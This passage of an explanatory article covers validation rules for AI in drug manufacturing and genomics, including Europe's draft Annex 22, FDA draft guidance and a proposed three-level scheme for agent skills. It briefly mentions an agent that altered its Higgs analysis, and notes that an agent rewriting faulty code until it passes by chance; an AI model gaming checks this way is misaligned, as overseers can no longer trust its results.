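A change in the data can matter as much as a change in the model. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes an AI tool that rated the risk of manufacturing problems. The company had trained it at a site that made sterile products and then used it at a packaging site, where the problem reports lacked familiar words such as "sterile". The tool rated every packaging problem as low or medium risk, although some should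 have been high. Staff approved each rating because it looked reasonable, and noticed the pattern only when they compared several months of ratings by site. Testing the tool on a few packaging problems already known to be high-risk would have revealed the error on the first day.

Laboratories also have to set their acceptance limits in advance. Under M10, if the controls fail, they may run the same prepared samples through the instrument again only if they have found a technical cause. In studies that compare two versions of a drug, they may not remeasure a sample because its result does not fit the expected pattern. An agent needs the same restriction, since it can rewrite its code in minutes. If each rewrite of a faulty analysis has a 10% chance of passing by luck, there is a 41% chance that at least one of five rewrites will pass. The change Moreno and colleagues' agent made to its Higgs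 analysis would be hard to justify under the rule against remeasuring unexpected results.

### Draft rules for AI

The European Union is drafting an AI annex to its guidelines on good manufacturing practice for medicines. The draft, PIC/S's *Annex 22*, covers only models that do not change during use and always give the same output for the same input. It says companies should not use large language models in critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity.

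The draft applies several familiar laboratory rules to the models it does cover. An expert must set the acceptance criteria before testing begins, and the model must perform at least as well as the process it replaces. The company must keep the test data from the model's developers and record how many times it uses them. After any change, the company must either retest the model or justify not doing so. The draft does not discuss fixed scripts that a language model wrote earlier. Such a script gives repeatable outputs and contains no model, so the exclusion of language models would not obviously apply to it.

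The rules are not final. The public consultation in 2025 drew about 1,300 comments. In February, the European Medicines Agency (EMA, 2026) expected to publish the final version by the end of the year, but its *Final Minutes* (2026) of a June meeting give early 2027. The position on language models may also change, because the comments suggested support for allowing them. According to EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, the agency held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July to ask experts how companies could validate models whose outputs vary, and whether there are critical decisions for which no safeguards would be enough.

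In the United States, the main text is FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), draft guidance on AI models that produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, but not on models used in drug discovery. According to a summary by the Digital Medicine Society (DiMe), the guidance defines credibility as trust, based on evidence, in a model's performance for one particular use. A drug company follows seven steps, starting with the question the model should help answer. The evidence it needs depends on how much the decision relies on the model and how serious a wrong decision would be. A model that provides the only evidence for a drug's dose would need much more testing than one that supports a clinical trial.

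The FDA guidance was still a draft in July 2026. That month, *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reported that turnover among the agency's leaders had made the pace of its AI plans uncertain. In January, the FDA and EMA had jointly published ten principles for AI in drug development (Al-Faruque, 2026, *EMA, FDA issue joint AI guiding principles for drug developers*).

### A proposal from genomics

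Researchers have proposed more specific rules for agents. Corpas, Guio and Fatumo (2026), in *Agentic genomics*, recommend that agents choose from a library of tested programs, called skills, instead of writing new code each time. This would make an agent's work more like a fixed laboratory method. They suggest three levels of validation:

| Level | Use | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Research grade | Exploring ideas | Tests with empty and damaged files; a researcher reviews every output |
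| Benchmarked | Publishable analyses | Also: published accuracy on reference data such as Genome in a Bottle, with known failures listed |
| Clinical grade | Patient care | Also: tests at several independent sites, fixed software versions and a full record of what the agent did |

An agent must also be able to replay its logged decisions exactly. This lets an inspector reconstruct a result, but the agent may make different decisions for the next patient. To discourage tuning to the test, Corpas and colleagues want the keepers of reference data to withhold part of it until a system is ready for evaluation, and to change the contents periodically. M10 requires a known-answer control in every run of drug measurements, but none of the three levels explicitly requires one in every run. An agent could pick a validated skill but give it coordinates from the wrong version of the human genome, and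 tests of the skill alone would not reveal the mistake.

Corpas and colleagues placed four existing systems at the lowest level, based on published evidence. One was ClawBio, which Corpas created. One of ClawBio's skills recommends drugs and doses based on a person's genes. When an early version was given an empty file, it reported that everything was normal and recommended doses for 51 drugs. In June 2026, the team gave the current version an empty file, a file without genetic data and a file that contained only comments, and it stopped with an error each time. It produced a complete report from the one valid file they gave it, but they do not say whether they compared its recommendations with known correct ones.
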